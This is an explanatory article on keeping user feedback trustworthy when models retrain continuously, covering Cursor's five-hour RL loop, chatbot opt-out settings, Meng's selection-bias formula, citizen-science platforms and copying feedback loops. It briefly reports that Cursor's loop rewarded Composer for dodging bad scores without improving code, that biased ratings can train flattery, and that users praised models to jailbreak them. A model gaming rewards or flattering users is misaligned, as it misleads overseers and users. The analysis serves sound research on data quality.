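# Keeping user-contributed training data trustworthy in continuously learning systems

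## How a deployed model learns from its users

A continuously learning system is a machine-learning model that its developer keeps retraining on data from the model's own use. The retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, while people are using the product. Developers of conventional models freeze the weights at release. Some coding assistants and some apps that identify plants from photographs learn continuously. Large chatbots come close, with longer gaps between updates.

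The new data comes from users. They rate, complain about and correct answers, upload pictures and hold long conversations, all of which counts as user-contributed data once a developer trains on it. Developers want this data because it is plentiful and has no good substitute. A company can build a convincing simulation of a computer for a coding model to practise on, but simulating the person giving the instructions is much harder. However, nobody selected or trained these contributors, and some may have reasons to mislead. Because every user of a model shares the same weights, training on one group's data can also change the answers everyone else gets.

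### One update cycle

A cycle starts when the developer deploys a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights. Software logs each user's prompt, the model's response and what the user did next, such as pressing a rating button, rewriting the answer or leaving. Another program can turn these logs into a reward signal, which is a number computed from the user's behaviour, or into training examples, which are texts for the model to imitate. Training then changes the weights to increase the reward or to make the model's output more like the examples. The developer runs a fixed set of tests on the new version to check whether any ability has got worse. If the results are acceptable, the new checkpoint replaces the old one, and its users generate the next batch of logs.

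Each logged exchange has the form (x, y, f), where x is the prompt and any conversation before it, y is the response, and f is the feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation for chat logs, with the user's next message in place of f. A five-turn conversation yields several overlapping triples, each with a longer history than the one before. Users supply f and their own messages in x. The model produces y and any earlier responses in x, but always in reply to something the user chose to send.

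### Ratings, reactions, corrections and raw text

An explicit rating is a user's deliberate judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs-down in ChatGPT. Ratings are well suited to preference tuning, which makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In the standard version, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, so it can score any answer, including ones no person has seen. The chat model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to make the kinds of answer that scored high more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because without one, training tends to produce answers that score well but read badly.

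Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Echo* that a score carries little information, because it marks an answer as preferred without showing why, or how to improve a poor one. Other kinds of feedback carry more information.

An implicit reaction is behaviour from which a developer infers a judgement that the user never formally gave. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the example of a user who asks whether water is wet, demands a YES or NO, gets a full sentence and replies "I said YES or NO only." The user pressed no button, yet the complaint is plain. Their method extracts a training signal from it by running the same model twice over its own response, once with the original prompt alone and once with the complaint added. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, the signal is

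A = log p(token | x, f, earlier tokens) − log p(token | x, earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the token. Suppose the superfluous words had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.06 after it. Then A is the natural logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3, and training pushes those words down. The word YES, which the complaint leaves as likely as before or makes likelier, keeps its place. No human labels anything at any point. There is also no separate check on whether the complaint was justified, so the method depends on users who complain about real faults.

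Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on about 14,000 real conversations, which gave some 50,000 triples. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test that compares its answers with a reference model's. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the second test (37.9 to 46.1) but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. The gains are modest, the data was noisy, and the experiment was a single round of training on old logs. The responses in those logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that ordinary conversations contain a usable signal, but not what happens when a model trains for months on reactions to its own responses.

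Corrections give a model more to learn from than reactions do, because the user supplies the better answer. Dong and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent built a system that learns from programmers using a tool that suggests code as they type. The system records the lines just before and after the gap where a suggestion appeared. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes those surrounding lines, the system takes whatever code is in the gap as the answer the model should have given. A second language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and automatic checks filter out noise. With training on this data, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

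Dong and colleagues describe the programmer's final code as ground truth. It is not ground truth in the stricter sense of a correct answer established independently of both the contributor and the model, since the contributor wrote it and may have started from the model's own suggestion. Its quality depends on the programmer wanting code that works. That is a good reason to trust contributions in a professional setting, but a weaker one where a wrong answer has no consequences for the user.

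Raw text is text contributed without a rating or correction, so f is empty. For example, a conversation with ChatGPT about a tax form can enter training even if the user doesn't rate or correct anything. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. For an image model, the equivalent is an unlabelled photograph.

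### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, was running an unusually fast version of the cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process for Composer, the company's own coding model, which edits files and runs commands on a user's instructions. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward.) Software in the editor converted users' actions into signals. In each cycle, Cursor collected billions of tokens from exchanges with the current checkpoint, condensed them into reward signals and adjusted all of the model's weights. It then ran tests on the new version, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of programming tasks, and released it if they showed no significant loss of ability. Each cycle took about five hours, enough time for four or five checkpoints a day.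 Most exchanges were short enough that the user reacted within an hour of the suggested edit.

The speed helped keep the training data "on-policy", meaning that the feedback concerned the behaviour of the model being trained. Such feedback is the most useful for training. After several updates, old logs describe the behaviour of a model that has since changed. Jackson and colleagues found that the reward was noisy even with fresh data, so progress required large batches. They expected stale data to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helped.

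Cursor measured the result with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of the product over the same period. With the updated Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Such differences matter commercially when a product has many users, and a comparison between live versions is better evidence than a rising training score. But Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users or the margin of error, and the first two measures are user reactions, the same sort of data that the loop trains on. An edit may stay in the code because nobody has yet noticed that it is wrong. On at least two occasions, the loop also rewarded Composer for behaviour that avoided bad scores without improving the code.

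### Chatbots and their default settings

Makers of consumer chatbots retrain periodically. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user of its chatbot Claude withdraws permission to train on their chats, the chats are left out of future training runs but remain in any run already under way and in models that have finished training. Training thus happens in separate runs, and a complaint a user makes today doesn't affect the weights until a later run includes it. Meta says it adds people's interactions with its AI features to its datasets on a "rolling, ongoing basis", a description that covers data collection but not the timing of training.

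*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the experience that models gather in deployment as discarded. This fits the many models that never change after release, but it is too strong for chatbots whose makers train on chats. The paper's proposed method, a loop of repeated play and retraining, improved small models over successive rounds of two text-based puzzle games. The result is weak evidence about learning from people, because a game reports accurately whether a move was legal, while feedback from users is not guaranteed to be accurate.

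Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, complained in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that nobody outside the AI companies knows what data they remove before training or how they clean the rest. Google gives some detail about one step, human review. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats with its chatbot Gemini, judge whether the responses were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality, and suggest better ones. Those suggestions help improve the models.

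Whose chats a company can train on depends on its settings. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, personal accounts (the Free, Plus and Pro plans) share conversations for training by default. Google likewise turns on Gemini's Keep Activity setting for users aged 18 or over, which lets it train generative models on chats and uploaded files, but not on audio and video from live conversations unless the user adds them. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users of Claude's consumer plans must choose at signup whether to allow training, and existing users had until October 8, 2025 to accept the new terms and choose. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed this as a move from opt-in to opt-out because the new policy permits training unless the user disables it. Meta's account of its training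 data doesn't mention a switch for interactions with its AI features. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company can train on code, prompts and editor actions if the user turns off Privacy Mode.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite default for business customers. OpenAI does not by default train on content from its business and education workspaces or from its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default for commercial products. The chats used for training therefore come disproportionately from private individuals.

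Pressing a rating button can override a user's opt-out from training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects it along with up to 24 hours of the user's recent chats and may use all of it to develop its models. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists material submitted through the thumbs button as data the company may train on, separately from data covered by the user's general permission. The training data these companies get from people who have opted out therefore comes mainly from conversations that prompted them to give feedback.

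### Citizen science and its four large platforms

Scientists who work with volunteers have faced a similar problem for decades. In citizen science, members of the public collect or classify research data, usually without formal training. eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs, collects checklists in which birdwatchers record the species they saw, how many of each, and where, when and for how long they looked. iNaturalist collects photographs and sound recordings of wild organisms, with a place and a date, and its users propose names for one another's finds. Pl@ntNet's app suggests a plant species from a photograph, and users can confirm or correct the suggestion. Zooniverse hosts many projects in which volunteers classify pictures, recordings or documents, mostly ones that scientists already have. It grew out of Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers sorted images of galaxies.

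How well a contribution can be checked depends on its form. *Seven Primary Data Types in Citizen Science Determine Data Quality Requirements* (2021), a review that drew on 293 papers, contrasts digital objects with reported observations. Many people can examine the same photograph, and Galaxy Zoo collected more than 30 classifications per object, enough to measure individual volunteers' errors. A second person can't examine a bird that has flown away, so eBird's researchers have instead estimated each observer's skill from that person's whole record. User feedback on AI shares features of both types. A developer can show a stored prompt and response to other raters, but often only the person who asked knows whether the response met their need.

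Volunteers and chatbot users also both choose what to contribute and when, differ widely in skill, and produce far more than experts could review. iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet train image-recognition models on what their users submit, so they are learning systems too, and Pl@ntNet recalculates the weight of each user's vote every night. Two differences limit the comparison. Many questions that people ask a chatbot have no single right answer, whereas a plant's species doesn't depend on how users vote. The platforms also keep each volunteer's history attached to a named account, while Anthropic separates chats from user IDs before using them, which protects privacy but makes it harder to learn whose feedback is reliable.

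### How the data goes wrong

Selection bias is error caused by a systematic difference between the data a developer receives and the data it could have received. A feedback loop occurs when a model's output influences the data used to train its next version. Poisoning is submitting data in order to change what a model learns.

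## Selection bias: whose data arrives and how to correct for it

Three things have to happen before a developer can train on a user's rating. The the user's settings must permit training, and by default those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business customers don't. The user must also choose to ask the chatbot the question, and someone who uses it for spreadsheets may take medical worries to a doctor instead. Finally, the user must bother to rate the answer.

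Volunteers' wildlife records have similar selection biases. Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues (2021), in *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data*, describe how volunteers favour places that are near home, easy to reach or known for many species. Volunteers also differ in how long and how skilfully they search, and they record some species more readily than others.

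The chance that a person's question leads to a rating is the chance that they take part, times the chance that they then submit the question, times the chance that they then rate the answer. It helps to separate these factors because a developer knows far more about some than about others. Its logs contain the unrated chats, so it can study the decision to rate. It cannot see the questions that users never submitted, and it has no record of people who never signed up.

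### What a small correlation costs

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the damage. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*,

error = ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f)

The error is the average over the recorded cases minus the average over all cases. The share of cases recorded is f, the standard deviation of the measured value is σ, and ρ is the correlation across all cases between the value and an indicator that equals 1 for recorded cases and 0 for the rest. If being recorded is unrelated to the value, ρ and the error are both close to zero.

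In the derivation, G is a case's value and R is an indicator that equals 1 if the case was recorded and 0 if not. The average of G over the recorded cases equals the average of R × G over all cases, divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the overall average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 indicator is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula. The identity needs no assumptions about how the cases came to be recorded, but it does assume the recorded values are right, so it doesn't account for errors such as a thumbs-up pressed by mistake.

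Suppose a chatbot has a million chats, half of which satisfy the user, and that satisfied users rate 1.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.5% (these rates are invented). The developer receives 7,500 favourable ratings and 2,500 unfavourable ones, so satisfaction appears to be 75% when it is actually 50%. Here f is 0.01, the square root is 9.95, and σ is 0.5, as it is for any even split between yes and no. An error of 0.25 therefore means that ρ = 0.25/(0.5 × 9.95), or about 0.05, a correlation that researchers in most fields would consider negligible.

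Meng converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate on average:

n_eff ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

In the example this comes to 0.0101 × 396, or 4. The 10,000 ratings are about as accurate as ratings from four users chosen at random, whose average would also typically be off by 25 points.

An analyst who mistook the ratings for a random sample would report 75%, plus or minus 0.85 percentage points. With 100 million chats and the same rating habits, the margin would shrink to less than 0.1 points around the same wrong figure. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Urging everybody to rate more doesn't help if satisfied users still rate three times as often as dissatisfied ones. If satisfied users rated 75% of their chats and dissatisfied users 25%, the developer would have half a million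 ratings, and the result would still be 75%.

Meng's main example was the 2016 US presidential election. Meng used a large survey to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Size does help once coverage is nearly complete, because (1 − f)/f then approaches zero. Meng concludes that records covering 80% of a population could well be more accurate than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate, but ratings that cover 1% of chats fall far short of that coverage.

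Nobody can calculate ρ from the recorded cases alone, since R equals 1 for all of them. Meng could calculate it because the election revealed the true vote, but a chatbot developer has no equivalent of an election result unless it arranges to get one.

Preference tuning depends more on comparisons between answers than on the overall average, which gives it some protection from selection bias. If satisfied users are three times as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate every kind of answer, all kinds look better than they are, but their ranking stays the same. The ranking can reverse when rating habits differ between kinds of answer. Suppose blunt answers satisfy 60% of users and flattering ones 50%. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate blunt answers, but satisfied users are three times as likely to rate flattering ones, blunt answers will score 60% and flattering ones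 75%, and training will favour flattery.

### Complete checklists and recorded effort

eBird's remedy starts with the form that volunteers fill in. Each birdwatcher states whether the checklist includes every species they detected and could identify. If it does, it is a complete checklist, and its gaps carry information. When a complete list from a wood has no wood thrush on it, the observer was there and did not find one. On an incomplete list, the same gap may only mean that the observer didn't think the bird worth writing down.

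Even a careful observer misses birds, so eBird also collects data on effort, including when the outing took place, how long it lasted, whether the observer stood still or travelled, how far, and how many people were looking. If a species goes unreported, an analyst can then treat that as weaker evidence of absence after ten minutes at noon than after three hours starting at dawn.

Johnston and colleagues measured the value of this information by comparing models with and without it. They used checklists from the coastal plain of the southeastern United States in the 2018 breeding season to predict how often birdwatchers would encounter a species at a given place. One model used only the sightings, another used only the incomplete checklists, and a third, the baseline, used all the checklists without adjustment. Four more models added refinements one at a time: dropping the incomplete lists,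 thinning out records from heavily visited places (spatial subsampling), dropping outings of unusual length or distance, and including the effort data as inputs. They ran each version 25 times, each time on a random three-quarters of the data, tested it on checklists from 2017 and on a standardized bird survey, and plotted its scores as differences from the baseline.

The version with every refinement did best, but some refinements helped much more than others. For the wood thrush, complete checklists brought the largest gain. Models restricted to sightings or to incomplete lists were much worse than the rest, while the next few refinements barely changed the scores. For the chuck-will's-widow, a camouflaged bird that calls at night, effort data brought the largest gain, probably because a daytime list gives almost no evidence about a nocturnal bird. Spatial subsampling made little difference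 for either species. Johnston and colleagues attribute this to dense data that covered the region's habitats well, and expect subsampling to matter more for estimating trends. When they cut the data to a tenth, the fully refined version's advantage shrank, but it never did worse than the other versions.

These results come from two species in one region, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But the largest gains came from information about how the observations were made, and that general lesson is still useful. eBird's screening of implausible records catches false sightings but doesn't correct for birds that nobody reported.

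Johnston and colleagues also fitted occupancy models, which separately estimate the probability that a species is present at a site and the probability that a visitor detects it if it is. Repeated visits make this possible. If each visit has a 30% chance of detecting a thrush that is present, ten visits will all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7^10), so ten blank lists are good evidence of absence. Occupancy models performed better than the others when complete checklists were missing. User feedback on AI calls for the same separation, between the probability that a user is dissatisfied and the probability that a dissatisfied user reports it.

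### Why more records of heather do not help

Effort data describes the visits people made, so it can't describe the places where nobody went. *We need to talk about nonprobability samples* (Boyd, Powney and Pescott, 2023) shows how much that can matter. In a nonprobability sample, nobody knows each case's chance of inclusion. The paper uses an example where the answer is known, the share of Britain's 229,772 one-kilometre squares in which common heather grows. Satellite maps and botanical surveys put it at 29.9%, but heather grew in only 21.3% of the 19,419 squares from which volunteers had submitted plant records.

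The correlation between whether a square was visited and whether it had heather was only −0.058, but by Meng's formula, the 19,419 squares were only as informative as 28 chosen at random. Boyd, Powney and Pescott then simulated a thousand random samples of 28 squares and a thousand samples of 19,419 squares with the volunteers' bias. The 95% confidence interval contained the true value for 94.4% of the small random samples and for none of the large biased ones.

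Boyd, Powney and Pescott report a similar case from public health. The largest survey of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States collected 250,000 responses a week, yet its estimates could be as inaccurate as those from a random sample of fewer than ten people. They ask researchers to assess the risk of bias formally, correct what they can and report what remains, rather than throw such data away.

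### What researchers have measured in chatbot feedback

The best evidence on when chatbot users give feedback comes from their messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows which conversations produce feedback in two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS came from a website where people compare models, and WildChat from a free service whose users agreed to share their logs. Users of both services were already self-selected, and the study does not compare the people who give feedback with those who don't.

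Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, counting as feedback any praise, correction, complaint, rephrased request or request for missing detail. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. From the fifth message onwards, nearly every message did (24 of 25 in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat). Praise was rare. Satisfied users can leave, so the conversations that continue are probably the ones with something left to fix. Written reactions would then overstate dissatisfaction, the reverse of the bias in the worked example, and a developer who combines them with button presses could be mixing data with opposite biases.

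The praise came from an unrepresentative set of conversations. In both collections, the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than prompts drawn at random. These prompts had the highest quality in WildChat but the lowest in LMSYS, where many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. Praise can therefore mean different things depending on who uses a service and why.

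Searching conversations for feedback also filters the data. When Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini search whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that human annotators had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback by the annotators' standard. The annotators' agreement with each other on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

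Liu and colleagues then trained small models on sets of 20,000 conversations. In most versions, GPT-4o-mini first rewrote the answers, sometimes with access to the user's complaint. The table shows the scores of one model, Vicuna-7B, after training on LMSYS conversations. MT-Bench has 80 fairly simple questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
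| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random conversations, rewritten answers | 6.37 | 28.9 |
| Conversations that drew complaints, rewritten answers | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| The same, rewritten with the complaint in view | 6.68 | 24.5 |
| Original answers, rewarding praise and penalizing complaints | 6.09 | 21.3 |

Training on conversations in which users complained helped the model on an easy test but hurt it on a hard one, WildBench. On WildBench, randomly selected conversations were at least as good for training as those in which users had pointed out a fault, and simply following users' praise and blame made the model worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because WildBench's requests are already precise, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows such requests less closely.

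Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that feedback is too noisy to use. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to repair them with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. With real complaints, the rates rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. When only the answer revised with a real complaint fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. GPT-4 assigned the scores in the table above, so they may understate how much the models learned from the complaints.

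The results with planted errors are more reliable, because the automatic check of whether a repair had worked agreed well with human annotators on those errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested the repair of single answers, whereas Liu and colleagues changed a model's weights. This difference matters because a complaint can improve the current answer while teaching the model a bad general habit.

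That risk is considerable, because many complaints concern only the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The model they used to sort real complaints classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. Training on the rest would impose individual users' tastes on everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose splitting each message into parts. They use corrections that any valid answer must satisfy to change the model's default behaviour, and optional preferences to train a separate component that determines case by case whether to apply them. They don't train on unrelated requests.

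### Weighting by the chance of a response

The standard statistical correction for unequal response is inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity, p, is the probability that a case enters the data. Each recorded case then counts for 1/p cases:

estimate = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/pᵢ

For chat ratings, yᵢ is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. A rating from a group that rates one chat in 200 stands for 200 chats.

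Suppose this time that only chat length affects whether users rate a chat. Half of the million chats are short. Users are satisfied with 80% of the short chats and rate 1.5% of them, whether satisfied or not. They are satisfied with 20% of the long chats and rate 0.5% of them. The raw ratings show 65% satisfaction. Weighting each short-chat rating by 67 and each long-chat rating by 200 makes each half count as about 500,000 chats, and the estimate is then the true 50%. The developer can calculate both weights from its logs.

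In the original example, however, satisfaction affected whether users rated. If length is related to neither satisfaction nor rating, weighting by length leaves the figure at 75%. Weighting works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each weighted group are equally likely to rate, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". Weights based on the rating rates of 1.5% and 0.5% would correct the original example, but to know those rates the developer would already have to know how many of the users who didn't rate were satisfied.

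Errors in small propensities can also badly distort the estimate. If the developer puts the rating rate for long chats at 0.1% when it is actually 0.5%, each of those ratings counts as 1,000 chats and the estimate drops to 30%. Analysts often cap extreme weights to limit the effect of such errors, but this lets some of the bias back in.

In *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, Boyd, Stewart and Pescott (2024) tested weighting and five related corrections on volunteers' heather records from two periods, 1987–1999 and 2010–2019. They adjusted mainly for altitude and protected land, which affect both where botanists go and where heather grows. Eleven of the twelve corrected estimates were closer to the truth than the raw figures. But in the later period none of the six methods gave an interval that contained the true value, and none came close to the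 true change between the periods. Adjusting for the two variables changed the correlation between visits and heather from −0.115 to −0.018 in the first period and from −0.057 to +0.035 in the second. A random sample of the same squares would typically have a correlation of about ±0.002.

The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. In an earlier version of the study, Boyd, Stewart and Pescott adjusted for more variables, and most of their estimates for the later period were worse than the uncorrected figure. A developer who feeds every logged attribute of a user into a weighting model runs the same risk. The variables to use are those that plausibly affect both the decision to rate and the quality of the answer.

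Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016) are more optimistic about volunteer data. In *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, they argue that most of its biases also occur in professional data and that existing statistical tools can deal with them. The comparison with professionals is fair, since single experienced observers counting moose from the air in Alaska recorded only 68% of the animals known to be there. The heather study only partly supports the claim about statistical tools, because the tools reduced the bias but neither removed it nor reliably measured what remained.

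Weighting cannot correct for people who never respond. Their response propensity is zero, so 1/p is undefined, and they have no ratings to weight. *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information in ecology* (Brown and Williams, 2018) states the general rule that inference based on selection probabilities extends only to units with some chance of selection. Suppose that a fifth of chats come from people who never rate, and that satisfaction among everyone else is 60% after a perfect correction. Overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the silent group's chats went well, to 68%, if all of them did. To narrow that range, the developer has to assume that the silent group resembles some other group, or find a way to get answers from it.

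### Corrections that a chatbot developer can use

The nearest equivalent of a complete checklist is a log that keeps unrated chats alongside rated ones. The developer can use it to calculate how often users rate each kind of answer, which is the minimum needed for weighting. Ratings from people who have opted out of training lack this context because their unrated chats stay out of the training data. For training purposes, these ratings resemble sightings reported without a complete checklist, which gave Johnston and colleagues poor results. A developer could exclude these ratings from estimates of how often something goes wrong or, if its privacy terms allow, store a count of each such user's unrated chats.

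The software can also record equivalents of effort, such as whether the rating button was visible, how long the answer stayed on screen and whether the user carried on working with it. A missing rating is less informative after two seconds than after ten minutes of reading. The equivalent of spatial subsampling would be a cap on how many examples one user or topic can supply. A cap is easy to apply and keeps a few prolific users from dominating, but the bird results give little reason to expect it to help much where coverage is already good.

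A developer could also have a language model score the unrated chats, but experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that its scores would be least reliable where users have information that the model lacks. The large model they used as a judge picked the properly repaired answer 87.7% of the time for errors that it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time for errors that it could fix only with a user's help.

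The most valuable correction is to choose chats at random and ask those users for a rating. The developer then controls who gets asked, and if everyone answers, ρ is close to zero. Four hundred answers would then measure satisfaction to within about five points, making them a hundred times as informative as the 10,000 volunteered ratings in the worked example. In practice, some users won't answer. Suppose the developer invites 2,000 users, and 33% of the satisfied and 27% of the dissatisfied reply. Measured satisfaction is then 55%, which is off by five points instead of 25. This improvement depends on the request narrowing the gap between the two groups' response rates. The developer can check this by making a stronger appeal to a random few of the non-responders, perhaps with a small reward, and comparing their answers with those of the users who replied to the first request.

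The random sample can also be used to estimate the rating rates that inverse-propensity weighting needs. If it shows that half of all chats satisfied the user, then the 7,500 favourable ratings came from about 500,000 satisfied chats, and the 2,500 unfavourable ones came from about 500,000 dissatisfied chats. The rating rates are therefore 1.5% and 0.5%, so each unfavourable rating should count three times as much as a favourable one. With the imperfect figure of 55%, the ratio would be about 2.5, which is still much better than weighting the two equally. The random sample thus sets the weights for the larger set of volunteered ratings. Meng likewise advises giving small, high-quality samples far more influence than their size suggests.

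Rating habits differ between subjects and languages, so each important group needs its own random sample. These habits may also change with every checkpoint, so the samples may need repeating, which is awkward for a company like Cursor that releases several checkpoints a day. Liu and colleagues note that direct requests for feedback can be disruptive, but 2,000 invitations among a million chats would interrupt only one chat in 500.

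Volunteered complaints are still useful for finding faults, even without correction for selection bias. Brown and Williams distinguish exploring data for patterns from testing whether a pattern is real, and consider opportunistic records better suited to exploration. If a user reports that a chatbot gets a tax threshold wrong and the developer confirms it, the fault exists, however unusual that user is. Developers can then use the random sample to find out how common such faults are and which ones training should address first.

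Random requests still reach only current users, so they don't correct for bias in who takes part. To do that, a developer has to recruit people who don't use the product, including some who have stopped using it. If 200 of 500 dissatisfied users leave and all 500 satisfied users stay, measured satisfaction rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though the system's answers haven't improved.

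## Feedback loops: when the model shapes its own training data

When a model's bad answers drive users away, the next batch of ratings looks better because those dissatisfied users have stopped rating. This is a small feedback loop. The model's output also affects what the remaining users submit. Some copy the model's answer and submit it as their own, some give high ratings to answers that please them, and some thank the model for work it failed to do.

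### Copied suggestions

iNaturalist's image-recognition model, which the site calls computer vision, lists likely species for a photograph, and a user can pick one instead of typing a name. Pl@ntNet works in a similar way, as *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (2024) describes. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, the site tries to release a newly trained model once a month. If a user picks a wrong suggestion without checking it, the model's error can return as a training label with a person's name on it.

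The main safeguard is that other users can add their own identifications. The site uses these to compute a consensus label called the Community ID. Observations whose name matches the Community ID get priority in training, even if they aren't Research Grade, the status a record reaches when at least two out of three users endorse the same name.

Extra votes help only if the voters look at the photograph themselves. In *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users*, a thread on iNaturalist's forum, one user objected that when several people pick the same suggestion, the algorithm in effect gets several votes. If half of all identifications were model suggestions copied without checking, and these were distributed at random, a quarter of the records with two identifications would rest on the model alone.

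The site's accuracy tests are poorly suited to catching such errors. For a comparison in iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, staff randomly picked 1,000 Research Grade records that the model had not trained on from each major group of organisms. They counted the model as correct when it agreed with the community's name. Another forum thread, *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, confirms that the model is compared with the community's name, not an expert's. If users copied a wrong name from an earlier model, the test counts the new model as correct when it repeats that name.

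### A toy model of copying

A toy model shows when copying becomes dangerous. It is a deliberate simplification, and its numbers are invented. Let e be the share of photographs that the current model gets wrong, a the share of labels that users copy from it unchecked, and h the error rate of the labels that people work out independently. The next model's error is then

e(next) = a × g × e + (1 − a) × h

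Here g is how much training amplifies errors. At g = 1, the next model repeats copied errors exactly as often as they occur in the data. Copied errors may push g above 1 because they are consistent. If a rare plant gets the same wrong name every time, a model can learn the mistake as a rule and apply it to more photographs. Scattered errors tend to cancel out in training, which would put g below 1.

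The error settles when e(next) equals e, which happens at

e = (1 − a) × h / (1 − a × g)

If h is 5% and g is 1.2, the error settles at 6.25% when users copy half of the labels (a = 0.5) and at 25% when they copy 80%. Once they copy about 83%, a × g reaches 1 and the error rises with every version without settling.

In this model, copying does lasting harm only if training amplifies the copied errors. When g is exactly 1, the error settles at h as long as some labels are independent. The size of g therefore matters as much as the share of copied labels, and is harder for a developer to observe.

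The damage can also build up slowly. With 80% copying and a starting error of 5%, the next version's error is 5.8%, and it takes 17 versions, or nearly a year and a half of monthly updates, to get halfway from 5% to 25%. When iNaturalist trained two models on different selections of photographs of the same species, their accuracy differed by less than about 2%. A monthly drift of 0.8 points would be hard to tell from that variation even if every test label were right.

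### How often iNaturalist's users copy

iNaturalist cannot measure a directly. The site puts a small icon on an identification when the user has chosen it from the computer vision list. But as iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* explains, the icon doesn't show whether the user followed the suggestion or already knew the species and used the list to save typing.

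*Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* (Bürger and Chory, 2024) examined the histories of 105,218 Research Grade records of paintbrushes, a genus of about 200 species, many of which look alike. When the first identification came from computer vision, it matched the later Research Grade name 53.3% of the time, compared with 48.5% for first identifications made without computer vision. In nearly half of the records that began with a suggestion, the community ended up with a different or more precise name. Unchecked copying can't account for more than 53.3% of those records, and some of the matches must have come from people who checked. With a at this upper limit of 0.533, the toy model settles at about 6.5%.

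That is fairly reassuring, but all of these records had attracted enough reviewers to become Research Grade, and iNaturalist can also train on records that haven't. Bürger and Chory also did not recheck the final names, so the higher match rate with computer vision could mean that the suggestions were good, or that reviewers went along with them. Either could also explain why records that started with computer vision reached Research Grade faster, in a median of 3.5 days compared with more than seven days for the rest.

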